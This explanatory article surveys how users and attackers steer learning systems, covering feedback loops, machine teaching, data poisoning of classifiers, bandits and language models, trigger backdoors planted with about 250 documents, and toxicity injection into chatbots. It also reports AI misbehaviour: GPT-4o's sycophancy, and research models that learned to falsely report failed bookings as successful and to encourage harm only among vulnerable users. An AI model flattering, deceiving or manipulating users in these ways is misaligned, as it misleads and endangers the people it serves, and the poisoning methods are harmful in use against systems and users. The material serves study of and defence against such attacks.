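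A stable model can still be a poor one. It predicts the data it produces as well as any model could, so the operator has no sign that a different model would have done better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. When the site predicts 40%, its average squared error is 0.24. It could cut the error to 0.20 by predicting zero and burying the video, since fewer people would click and their behaviour would be easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Neither kind of model necessarily suits the visitors, whose wishes enter the rule only through their clicks.

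D(θ) also covers people who game the model they face. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of loan applicants who open many credit cards to raise their credit scores. They act strategically to get a loan from the current model. The bank's next model will reflect what they did, but this effect is passive feedback because they need not care what that model looks like.

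### A second party with its own target

Now suppose that a group supplies a share α (alpha) of the training data and wants the weights to reach a target, θ*. The operator's data become

(1 − α) D(θ(t)) + αA,

where A is the distribution of examples that the group chooses to send. Everybody else reacts to the model as before, and the operator applies the same retraining rule to the mixture.

Say that a tenth of the video site's visitors are fans who agree to click on the video every time. The rule becomes

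θ(t+1) = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.5 θ(t)) + 0.1 × 1.

The fans raise the prediction from its stable point of 40% to 46% in one round. The site then shows the video more prominently, other visitors click on it more often, and the prediction settles at about 51%. This passive feedback nearly doubles the fans' effect, from 6 percentage points to about 11.

To get a prediction of exactly 45%, the fans would have to work backwards from the site's rule. Clicking 45% of the time would raise the prediction only to about 41%, because the other visitors hold it down. The fans would need to click 67.5% of the time and keep doing so, since the prediction would slide back to 40% if they stopped.

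Working backwards like this is the subject of machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Machine learning starts with data and looks for weights. Machine teaching starts with the weights and looks for data. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, wrote it as one optimisation inside another. The teacher chooses examples to minimise

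(distance between the trained model and the target) + η × (cost of the examples),

where η (eta) sets how much the cost matters, and the trained model is whatever the learner's own algorithm produces from those examples.

The operator's algorithm optimises the weights to fit the data, while the group chooses data that will lead to the weights it wants. The algorithm can work perfectly and still result in a model that suits the group, because the group chose the data with the algorithm in mind.

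Zhu and colleagues show that a teacher who chooses the examples can train a system with far fewer of them. A spam filter, for instance, might have to find the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which a message counts as spam. With randomly chosen, correctly labelled messages, it needs about 1,000 examples to place the cut-off to within 0.001. If the filter can choose which messages to ask about, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs about ten. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. In a public system, everyone else's messages would outnumber those two, so the size of the group trying to steer it matters as well as the group's skill.

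A teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Some algorithms are designed to shrink their estimates towards zero, so a teacher who wants a value of 2 may have to supply an example that points to 4. Outsiders rarely know such details about a commercial system, but they can send it something, watch what it does and adjust, and online learning gives them repeated chances to do so. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) models an attacker who sees each training example before the learner does and can alter it. The attacker cannot know which examples will arrive next, so it estimates them from past ones, plans several steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. It can also see the learner's weights after every update, a large advantage that the public seldom has.

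How often a system updates affects whether steering it is worthwhile. Zrnic and colleagues compare a spam filter that stays in place for months with one that retrains every couple of hours. Against the slow filter, spammers do best by writing messages that beat the current version. Against the fast one, spammers who change their messages only once a week do better by anticipating how it will react, because it will adapt long before their next change. Ride-hailing drivers have similarly logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then returned. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, for one standard kind of classifier, both the operator and the users do better when the users move first.

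Writers in this field use "steering" in two opposite senses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mostly mean a platform pushing its users towards behaviour it prefers. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "user-side steering", which is the sense that matters here.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, passive feedback affected ChatGPT, one of the world's most widely used chatbots. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI released an update that made the model much too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

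OpenAI updates its models partly by preference tuning, in which it scores a model's answers using several reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

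The chatbot could become flattering without anyone wanting it to, because people were somewhat more likely to press thumbs-up when an answer agreed with them. Across a service with 500 million weekly users, that slight preference gives training a consistent direction.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and went with the users' judgement. The launch decision therefore had the same bias as the training signal. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

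In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, this was one turn of the loop. People's reactions to earlier versions shaped the new one, but OpenAI withdrew it before training a successor on reactions to the flattery, so nobody knows where the process would have settled. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

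Later research suggests that ratings only partly explain why language models flatter. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models whose makers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference tuning, the models' scores on three tests of flattery were already at least 92% of their later level. Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the flattery to the example conversations that developers choose for an earlier stage. Their result does not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of flattery in GPT-4o, because they studied other models, which had learned from published datasets. Other evidence suggests that people's preferences do encourage flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an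 analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

### Experiments with simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already run the loop for many rounds with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

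Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave high ratings for support, and the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error and marked the model down for mentioning it, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

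Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing harmful conversations with a second model worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

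An attacker can produce something very similar by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Here no simulated user was trying to plant one, so finding that a model harms one narrow group is weak evidence that somebody intended the harm.

The users in these experiments were artificial, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward harm. They acknowledged that one setting, in which people who took bad advice enjoyed the results, was unrealistic. The models were also small and are now old. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern in two somewhat newer models of about the same size. They trained the models, which were told to stay truthful, on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour, such as misdescribing a product or inventing facts, rose in nine of ten comparisons.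 Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but disinformation fell in the other model's posts. El and Zou also showed sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. The simulated customers were therefore a fair guide to what persuades real ones, at least for that model and task.

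### A test for steering

The data alone may not reveal whether anybody is steering. If a group sends the same mixture of examples every week, the operator sees data that depend on its model in a predictable way, as any public's data would. A tenth of visitors who loved a video would produce the same clicks as a tenth who had agreed to promote it. The two groups differ in how they would behave in other circumstances, so a useful test is whether the users would send something different if the model had already moved where they want it.

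For this comparison, the users must see the same output in both cases, because anyone may react differently to a different answer. They must also believe that the model will stay the same whatever they send. Otherwise, a group that has reached its target might keep sending the same data to hold the model there, as the fans aiming for 45% would have to.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to this test in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player and recruited 750 people. They told half that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the others only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's tastes. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people believed about the future. The two halves behaved differently on almost every measure. People who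 were told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes also pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who were told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted to real services in this way, and some ignored songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many like them.

Many people who used Tay's echo command wanted a funny screenshot, which they got within seconds. They would have had the same reason to send the command if nothing could change Tay's later behavior. By this test they were abusing the bot but not steering it, even if Microsoft later trained on what they typed. Other trolls may have hoped to ruin Tay, without caring what it turned into. Zhang and colleagues have a category for such attacks, which push a model away from a good state instead of towards a chosen one. Someone with that aim would lose interest once the bot was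 beyond repair, so they were steering, but towards a very broad target.

Suppose one group of users rates more harshly than others, giving a thumbs-up to only half of the answers that other people would approve. Its members would rate each answer the same way regardless of how their ratings affected the model, so their feedback is passive. It can still change the model a lot, particularly on subjects that mainly interest that group. The formula with α and A applies equally well to these users and to conspirators, so a large or lopsided influence does not prove intent.

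People who use a coding assistant such as Cursor accept or reject its suggestions all day, and the company can train on their choices. A programmer who rejects a broken line because they need working code is giving passive feedback. They would reject fewer suggestions if the model improved, but they would reject that same line no matter how good the next version is going to be. A programmer who rejects working code to teach the assistant a preferred style is steering it.

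An organisation that thinks a chatbot's answers about a court case are unjust might ask its supporters to find those answers and mark them down. Each supporter may sincerely think the answer is bad, but the organisation is steering the model by choosing which answers receive honest ratings. If the operator had already corrected the model for good, the organisation would have no reason to send people looking for old answers. Zhu and colleagues allow for this kind of steering when they distinguish a teacher who may label examples falsely from one who must label them truthfully and can only choose which to show.

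Whether such a campaign counts as "poisoning" depends on what the operator wants, but the operator's wishes don't determine who is right. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) groups coordinated changes to data with data strikes, in which people withhold their data, as ways for users to gain leverage over a company. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes listeners who coordinate changes to their playlists so that a streaming service will recommend underrepresented artists more often. It stresses that their behaviour is authentic, unlike attacks that use artificial and sometimes malicious data.

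AI crawlers are programs that collect web pages, including for use as training data. A person who writes a page only so that future models will repeat its contents is steering those models, even if they act alone and every word is true. A charity might do this to correct a false story about itself. Someone who writes a recipe for human readers affects the same models passively. Many company websites fall between the two, because the company would have published most of the text anyway and adapted only some of it for machines.

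### Intent, coordination and adaptation

Coordination, hostile intent and knowledge of the system often occur separately, although people tend to picture steering as involving all three. The listeners studied by Cen and colleagues adapted to the algorithm as they understood it, but they didn't coordinate or mean any harm. The loan applicants with many credit cards adapt to the bank's current model without intending to change it. A campaigner who marks down the same answer every day has a clear intention but may know nothing about how the system trains. A thousand people can follow a link to a funny reply and all press thumbs-up at about the same time without any of them thinking about the system's next version.

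Ratings are the hardest data to classify. A person who skips a dull song benefits at once, but pressing thumbs-down usually brings no immediate benefit. Many people who press it presumably hope, at least vaguely, for better answers in future, and some would not bother if they knew the model would no longer change. On a strict reading of the test, they are all steering a little. The flattery in GPT-4o still counts as a result of passive feedback, because these hopes concerned individual answers, and there is no sign that anybody was trying to make the chatbot flatter people in general.

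An operator could run a rough version of the test by announcing that it will not train on ratings for a month. People who rate out of habit or annoyance would mostly continue, while people rating as part of a campaign would have reason to stop or try another channel. Some ordinary users would stop too, so a general fall in ratings would prove little. A fall concentrated on one subject, among accounts that had previously rated the same answers in the same way, would be much better evidence of steering.

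## How much a small coordinated group can change

How far a group can move a learning system depends on the group's share of the training data, the values the system accepts, when the data arrive, and how much everyone else sends on the same subject. Most of these effects appear even in a system that stores a single number.

### A system that keeps one number

Suppose a chatbot stores one number, θ, for how much its users like jokes. Each message supplies a new value, x, and the system moves θ a small part of the way towards it:

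θ ← θ + η(x − θ).

Here η is the step size. (In the machine-teaching formula it stood for the weight on cost.) Ordinary users send values that average 0, while a group supplies a share α of the messages and always sends the value c. The average incoming value is then

(1 − α) × 0 + α × c = αc,

and θ settles near αc. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use almost the same system as their basic example of online data poisoning.

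If the group supplies 5% of the messages and wants to hold θ at 1, it must send a value of 20 in each one, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. This works only if the system accepts values that large. If the operator clips the inputs, so that any value above 1 counts as 1 and any value below −1 counts as −1, the group can move θ only to about 0.05, however long it keeps going. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) makes a similar distinction between weak defences, which a simple attack can defeat with few examples, and strong ones, which no number of planted examples can defeat.

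On average, each update closes a fraction η of the distance θ has left to move, so a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of the original distance remains after n updates. With η = 0.01, θ covers 90% of the distance in about 230 updates, since 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.1. Only about 12 of those messages would come from the group. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, and a system that updated once per tweet at that rate would make 230 updates in less than two and a half minutes.

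The group can go further by sending its messages together. With clipped inputs, 100 messages spread evenly among 2,000 leave θ near 0.05. The same 100 messages in an unbroken run would carry it from 0 to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Then 230 ordinary messages would remove 90% of the burst's effect. A burst therefore suits a group that wants to influence the system at a particular moment, such as when the operator saves a copy for release.

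### A small share of everything can be most of one subject

A chatbot's answers on different subjects depend on partly different data, so a group's share of all the traffic can be very misleading. Suppose a group supplies 1% of a chatbot's messages, all on a subject that makes up 0.1% of everyone else's. Its share of the data on that subject is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

If the system kept a separate clipped average for the subject, the group could push that average to 0.91. The same messages would move an average over all subjects by only 0.01. The group would supply about 9% of the data on a subject that made up 10% of everyone else's messages.

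A small group can most easily change what a system says about rare subjects, because few other people supply data on them. A small company or a local politician is an easier target than the weather, and an invented phrase that nobody else uses is easier still. An operator who checks only whether any group dominates the overall traffic will miss a group that dominates one rare subject. Subjects are not fully separate in a neural network, because the same weights affect many of them. Ordinary data on related subjects can therefore limit the group's influence, and the group's data can also change answers it didn't intend to change.

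The same arithmetic applies to Tay, if it learned from users at all. Few ordinary users would have written to a bot for young adults about the Holocaust, so a few hundred trolls could have sent nearly everything it received on that subject. Even if Microsoft had published the trolls' share of all Tay's traffic, we could not have worked out from that figure alone how much they could have taught it.

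### Choosing each example in turn

The group in these cases sends the same value every time. An attacker who plans a sequence of examples can have more effect. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied attacks on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The classifiers learned by gradient descent, adjusting their weights slightly after each example to reduce their error on it. The attacker could change at most K examples, and every input had to stay between −1 and 1.

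This attacker knows the whole stream of data in advance, the learning algorithm and any defences. Wang and Chaudhuri defended this assumption by arguing that outsiders can often work out a system's settings and that relying on secrecy is bad practice. They considered attackers who care only about the final classifier and attackers who care about its behaviour throughout. For the second kind, they designed an attack that changes a run of early examples to teach the system a wrong rule, then changes occasional later ones to stop unaltered data from correcting it.

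In experiments, attackers who exploited the order of the data did significantly more damage than those who ignored it. Spoiling only the final classifier was easier than spoiling it throughout learning. Classifiers whose step size shrank quickly were also more vulnerable, probably because clean examples that arrive late move the weights too little to undo the damage.

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker does not know the future data, treated poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through changing wind. The state of the system is its current weights together with the next honest example, which the attacker can alter. For a targeted attack, each step costs

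λ × (distance of the weights from the target) + (size of the change to the example),

where λ (lambda) sets how much the target matters. The attacker tries to minimise the total, with later steps counting for less.

Zhang and colleagues proved that having to estimate the future data adds at most

γCε ÷ (1 − γ)²

to the attacker's total cost. Here ε (epsilon) is the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, C is the highest possible cost of one step, and γ (gamma) is the weight of each step's cost relative to the one before. If the data come from a finite set of possible examples, their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, so watching four times as many examples halves it.

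The bound guarantees nothing to an attacker who has seen little data. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 90Cε, but the total cost can never exceed 10C, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.11. It also assumes that the attacker knows how the system updates and can alter examples that other people sent, whereas a group of users can usually only add its own.

### Systems that learn by trial and error

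Many websites choose what to show by trial and error. A bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, repeatedly picks one of several options, observes a reward such as a click, and gradually favours the options with the highest rewards. One common version, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the highest average reward so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, in case its estimates for the others are wrong. Another, UCB, adds a bonus to the average of any option it has rarely tried.

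*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who can change each reward on its way from the website to the algorithm. The attacker wants the algorithm to pick an inferior option, the target, almost every time. To do this, the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers the reward whenever the algorithm tries anything else. Raising the target's rewards would take more tampering, because the attacker would have to do it every time the algorithm chose the target.

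Once the attack has made the target option look best, ε-greedy tries the others only in its random picks. These become rarer over time, so the attacker has to act less often. If the chance of a random pick in round t is proportional to 1/t, the number of random picks over T rounds grows like log T. For each one, the attacker has to lower the reward by roughly the amount by which that option beats the target. The total reduction therefore grows only logarithmically, and Jun and colleagues proved the same for UCB.

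In a simulation of the attack, ε-greedy chose between two options, with a 1/t chance of picking at random in round t. It picked the worse option in 6 of 10,000 rounds without the attack and in 9,994 with it. Only about ten of the 10,000 picks are random on average, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.8. Extending the run to a million rounds would add fewer than five more.

In simulations of UCB, one large change near the start made the better option look so bad that the algorithm avoided it for a very long time. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) established a lower limit on how much an attacker must alter the rewards to steer UCB, and a known attack almost matches that limit. The paper also suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random.

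These results overstate what users can do, because the attacker can alter anyone's reward by any amount. A visitor to a news site can only click or not click. Suppose 60% of ordinary visitors click on article A when they see it and 50% click on article B. A group that makes up a share α of visitors always clicks on B and never on A. Article B does better when

0.5(1 − α) + α > 0.6(1 − α),

which requires α to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. If ordinary visitors clicked on A only 51% of the time, about 1% would be enough. A small group can therefore tip a close contest, and the algorithm does the rest by showing the winner to nearly everyone.

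### A guarantee for groups of a given size

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) considers a more realistic case, in which the group's members can change only their own data and all follow the same instructions. They want a classifier to attach a chosen label to anything that carries a signal, such as an unusual formatting symbol in a résumé. Each member adds the signal to their own example and changes its label to the chosen one.

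Let S(α) be the group's success, meaning how often the trained classifier gives the chosen label when somebody adds the signal to a new example. If the classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α.

ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary examples that already carry the signal. Δ (delta) measures how strongly those examples favour some other label over the group's chosen label. It is 0 if the chosen label is already the most common one for every version of the signal, and 1 if some version never has the chosen label and always has the same other label. The factor (1 − α)/α is the number of other people's examples for each example from the group.

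The formula describes a contest at each version of the signal. The group wins there if its examples outnumber the margin by which everyone else's favour a rival label. A group that makes up 1% of users, with a signal that appears in 0.1% of ordinary data, is sure of at least 90% success even when Δ = 1:

1 − 0.001 × 99 = 0.901.

These proportions match the example of the rare subject, where the group supplied 91% of the relevant data. If the signal appears in 1% of ordinary data, the guarantee falls to 1%. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ = 0 and a group of any size succeeds.

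That last conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions of unlimited data and a perfect classifier. A real classifier may never pick up a pattern that appears only twice. The theorem also assumes that the members' original data resemble everybody else's. Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of imperfect classifiers in August 2024. In a 2025 paper, Battiloro and colleagues gave a version for a single group that replaces Δ with (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε now measures how far the classifier departs from the ideal. An ε of 0.05 lowers the 90% guarantee to about 88%.

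Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. In more than 2,000 training runs, they trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. The coordinated group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words of its résumés and changed their labels to a chosen skill. With fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data, the group reliably controlled the model's output on new résumés containing the dash.

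Freelancers may be unable to choose their own labels, so in a second test the group changed only the text, adding the dash to résumés that already had the chosen label. To make the model list the skill, the group had to change about 10% of the résumés with that label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. This did not consistently make the skill the top prediction. Both methods worked better when the researchers trained the model for longer, so an operator who fits a model more closely to the data also fits it more closely to the group's changes.

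A group that sees the weights after every update can aim for more than a single signal. Hardt and colleagues proved that it can steer a system trained by gradient descent to a chosen set of weights, provided that ordinary data do not pull too strongly against it along the way. The group's examples must first cancel everyone else's pull on the weights. If the group supplies a fraction α of the data, its examples must on average pull (1 − α)/α times as hard as the ordinary ones, or 19 times as hard for a 5% group. In the one-number system, where ordinary values average 0 and the target is 1, the group's values must therefore be 20, which is 19 above the target. The result depends on the group being able to pull that hard, which clipping prevents.

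### Counts and shares in language-model training

A language model's training data can run to hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even 0.1% of that would be more text than most groups could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning a model takes a fixed share of its training data or a fixed number of documents.

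The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

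The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. At the standard ratio of training data to model size, that was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of documents, rather than their share of the data, therefore predicted success. One person could write a program to produce 250 such documents in minutes.

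Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The number of planted items also mattered in an experiment that used ratings instead of documents.

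Hardt's formula suggests that this happens because almost nobody else uses the trigger, so ξ is close to 0 and the attacker supplies nearly all the evidence about what should follow it. Adding clean text doesn't counteract the poison because it adds no evidence about the trigger. The fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation, because the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests, while the number of harmful requests with a proper refusal always equalled the number of poisoned ones.

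Souly and colleagues tested narrow behaviours that appear only after a trigger, and they said that more complex ones might need more data. Their results therefore do not show that 250 documents can change what a model writes about a famous politician, when millions of its other training documents discuss that person. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the training that developers later use to make a model safe. Their largest model was small compared with current commercial systems.

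The poisoned text must also reach the training data. If a chatbot's operator trained on a random one in 1,000 conversations, a group would have to hold about 250,000 conversations to get 250 of them included. Planting a document on a web page that many crawlers collect is much easier.

### Groups that want different things

Popular systems can attract several campaigns at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents the first framework for studying such cases. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) then shows what each group can still guarantee itself when it has only partial knowledge of the others.

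If several groups of equal size teach the same label for the same signal, they have the power of one group of their combined size. If they use unrelated signals, each has only the power of its own size, so ten groups that together make up 5% of users have the power of 0.5% each. If they teach different labels for the same signal, none is guaranteed any success, except where ordinary data already favour its label. In simulations with four equal groups that together supplied 40% of the data, the average guaranteed success was 97% when the groups taught the same label and close to zero when they taught different ones.

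Battiloro and colleagues also trained real classifiers on data that two groups had edited. One kind of classifier met the guarantee in all 60 set-ups and another in 58. The guarantee is conservative, however, and gave no assurance in 17 of the 60 set-ups.

A group can still succeed when its success isn't guaranteed. In the rare-subject example, suppose one group supplies 1% of all messages, a rival supplies 0.8%, and everyone else's messages on the subject make up about 0.1%. In a clipped average, the two groups mostly cancel each other out, and the result falls from 0.91 to about 0.11. A classifier that picks the most common label would still give the larger group's answer every time, because 1% is more than the other two shares combined. Opposition gradually reduces a group's effect on an average, but it may have no effect on a classifier until the rival is nearly as large.

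To erase an association, such as the link between a company and a well-known scandal, a group has to outweigh all the ordinary users whose data support it. A group that is adding something can avoid this opposition by choosing a signal that nobody else uses. Battiloro and colleagues found that erasing an association gets harder as the share of people outside the coordinated groups rises.

### Noise, slow updates and ignorance

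In practice, messages vary from one to the next, and θ fluctuates with them. If ordinary users send 1 and −1 equally often and η = 0.01, the typical fluctuation is about

√(η ÷ (2 − η)) ≈ 0.07.

This is larger than the 0.05 by which a 5% group can shift the clipped average. Despite the group's efforts, θ would be below zero about a quarter of the time. The shift would be visible only in an average over a longer period.

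Noise that an operator adds during training can weaken a group more directly. *Crowding Out The Noise* examined a privacy technique that limits each example's influence on the model's weights and adds random noise to every update. The technique made groups of a given size less successful, although a larger group could make up for some of the loss. Noise in everyone else's data has the opposite effect. When Hardt and colleagues randomised some of the labels in the résumé data, the group that could change only its text became much more successful because it had weaker evidence to compete with.

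Slower updates delay a group without lowering the level it can eventually reach, so they protect best against people who lose interest quickly. With η = 0.001 instead of 0.01, θ takes about 2,300 updates to cover 90% of the distance. A group that gave up after 230 would have moved it only about 21% of the way. The smaller step also averages out more of the ordinary variation. The typical fluctuation falls to about 0.02, so a patient group's shift of 0.05 would stand out clearly.

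Whether people stay in a campaign depends partly on what they gain. Hardt and colleagues note that anyone who benefits without joining has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose success is worth 1 to each member, outsiders get half the benefit, and the burden of taking part subtracts 0.2. Joining is worthwhile only once the group's success exceeds 0.4, so the campaign may never start unless somebody compensates the early members. Tay's trolls avoided this problem because each got an immediate reward in the form of a screenshot.

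A group most needs to know how a system learns when it has a precise target. A 5% group that sends 20 to the one-number system will move θ to 1 if the operator accepts every value, to 0.05 if the operator clips them, and not at all if the operator discards extreme values. The group could find out by experiment which of these the operator does, but only if it can see some effect of what it sends. Planting a rare signal takes much less knowledge. The group in the résumé experiment had to know only that the platform would train on its members' text and labels, and that hardly anyone else used the dash.

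## Steering through what users write

An operator can reuse what people write to a chatbot either by training the model on their messages or by storing the messages and looking them up when somebody else asks something similar. Nobody has shown that Tay's weights changed while it was public, although popular accounts assume that Microsoft trained it on users' messages. Experiments on other systems have shown that both methods can let some users alter the answers others receive.

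### Training on conversations

In dialogue-based learning, an operator regularly retrains a deployed chatbot on its conversations with users. The operator logs the conversations and selects the ones worth learning from, often with a program that discards poor replies. It then fine-tunes the model on the selection, releases the new version to everyone, and repeats the process with the new version's conversations. This costs much less than repeatedly collecting conversations between people.

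Each training example is a few lines of conversation followed by a reply for the model to imitate. The operator takes these replies only from users, because training the bot on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. If the bot says it is 45 degrees outside and the user asks whether it will rain, training on this exchange makes the model more likely to ask about rain when somebody tells it the temperature.

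If a chatbot learns to imitate users' replies, a user who answers a weather report with an insult gives it an example in which the insult is the right reply. If Tay had learned this way, the trolls could have taught it abuse by being abusive, without using the echo command.

### The toxicity injection experiments

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, tested how easily hostile users could exploit this cycle. The researchers, all at Virginia Tech, used two small chatbots. They built one by training BART, a language model with 140 million weights, on everyday dialogues from websites for learners of English. The other was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to teach it empathy, knowledge and personality.

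Other chatbots played the ordinary users, because experiments with people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Each of the two chatbots held 24,000 conversations of ten turns. Automated hostile users joined between 1% and 40% of these conversations and sent abuse on each of their turns. The researchers then fine-tuned each chatbot on a random half of the examples, and did this five times. They tested the new versions on 1,000 polite and 1,000 abusive snippets of conversation and used a classifier to count the toxic replies.

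The table gives the share of toxic replies when the hostile users were themselves run by a chatbot trained on abusive Reddit comments.

| Conversations poisoned | BART, polite messages | BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, polite messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
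| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

With 1% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot gave a toxic reply to about one polite message in 800 but to nearly one abusive message in ten. This is probably because hostile users supplied most of the examples of how to answer abuse. The ordinary conversations all began with harmless remarks and would have contained few such examples. To change the replies to polite messages, hostile users had to outweigh the examples from everyone else.

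The true rates were probably higher than the table shows, because the researchers had tuned their classifier to avoid false alarms, and it missed about a third of the toxic comments in a separate test. But they took the abusive snippets from Reddit threads in which the next reply was also toxic, which made a toxic answer as likely as possible.

Abuse that suited the conversation usually worked better than abuse chosen at random. When the hostile users sent random abusive tweets in 30% of conversations, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 1.5% of polite messages, compared with 22% in the table. Weeks and colleagues suspected that BlenderBot was less affected because of the conversations Facebook had trained it on.

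They also tried to plant a backdoor that would make the chatbots toxic only in reply to messages containing a chosen word. Somebody could use such a backdoor to abuse people who mention a particular political belief or minority group. To plant it, the hostile user wrote a harmless sentence containing the word, waited for the bot to answer, and then sent an insult. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 75% of polite messages containing the word and 1.3% of polite messages without it.

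BlenderBot hardly learned to answer the trigger word with insults when the insults in its training data varied. When they were more repetitive, its replies to the word were toxic 71% of the time with 10% of conversations poisoned, and 99.5% of the time with 30% poisoned. Less than 1% of its replies to other polite messages were toxic. Repetitive insults are also easier for an operator to find in the data.

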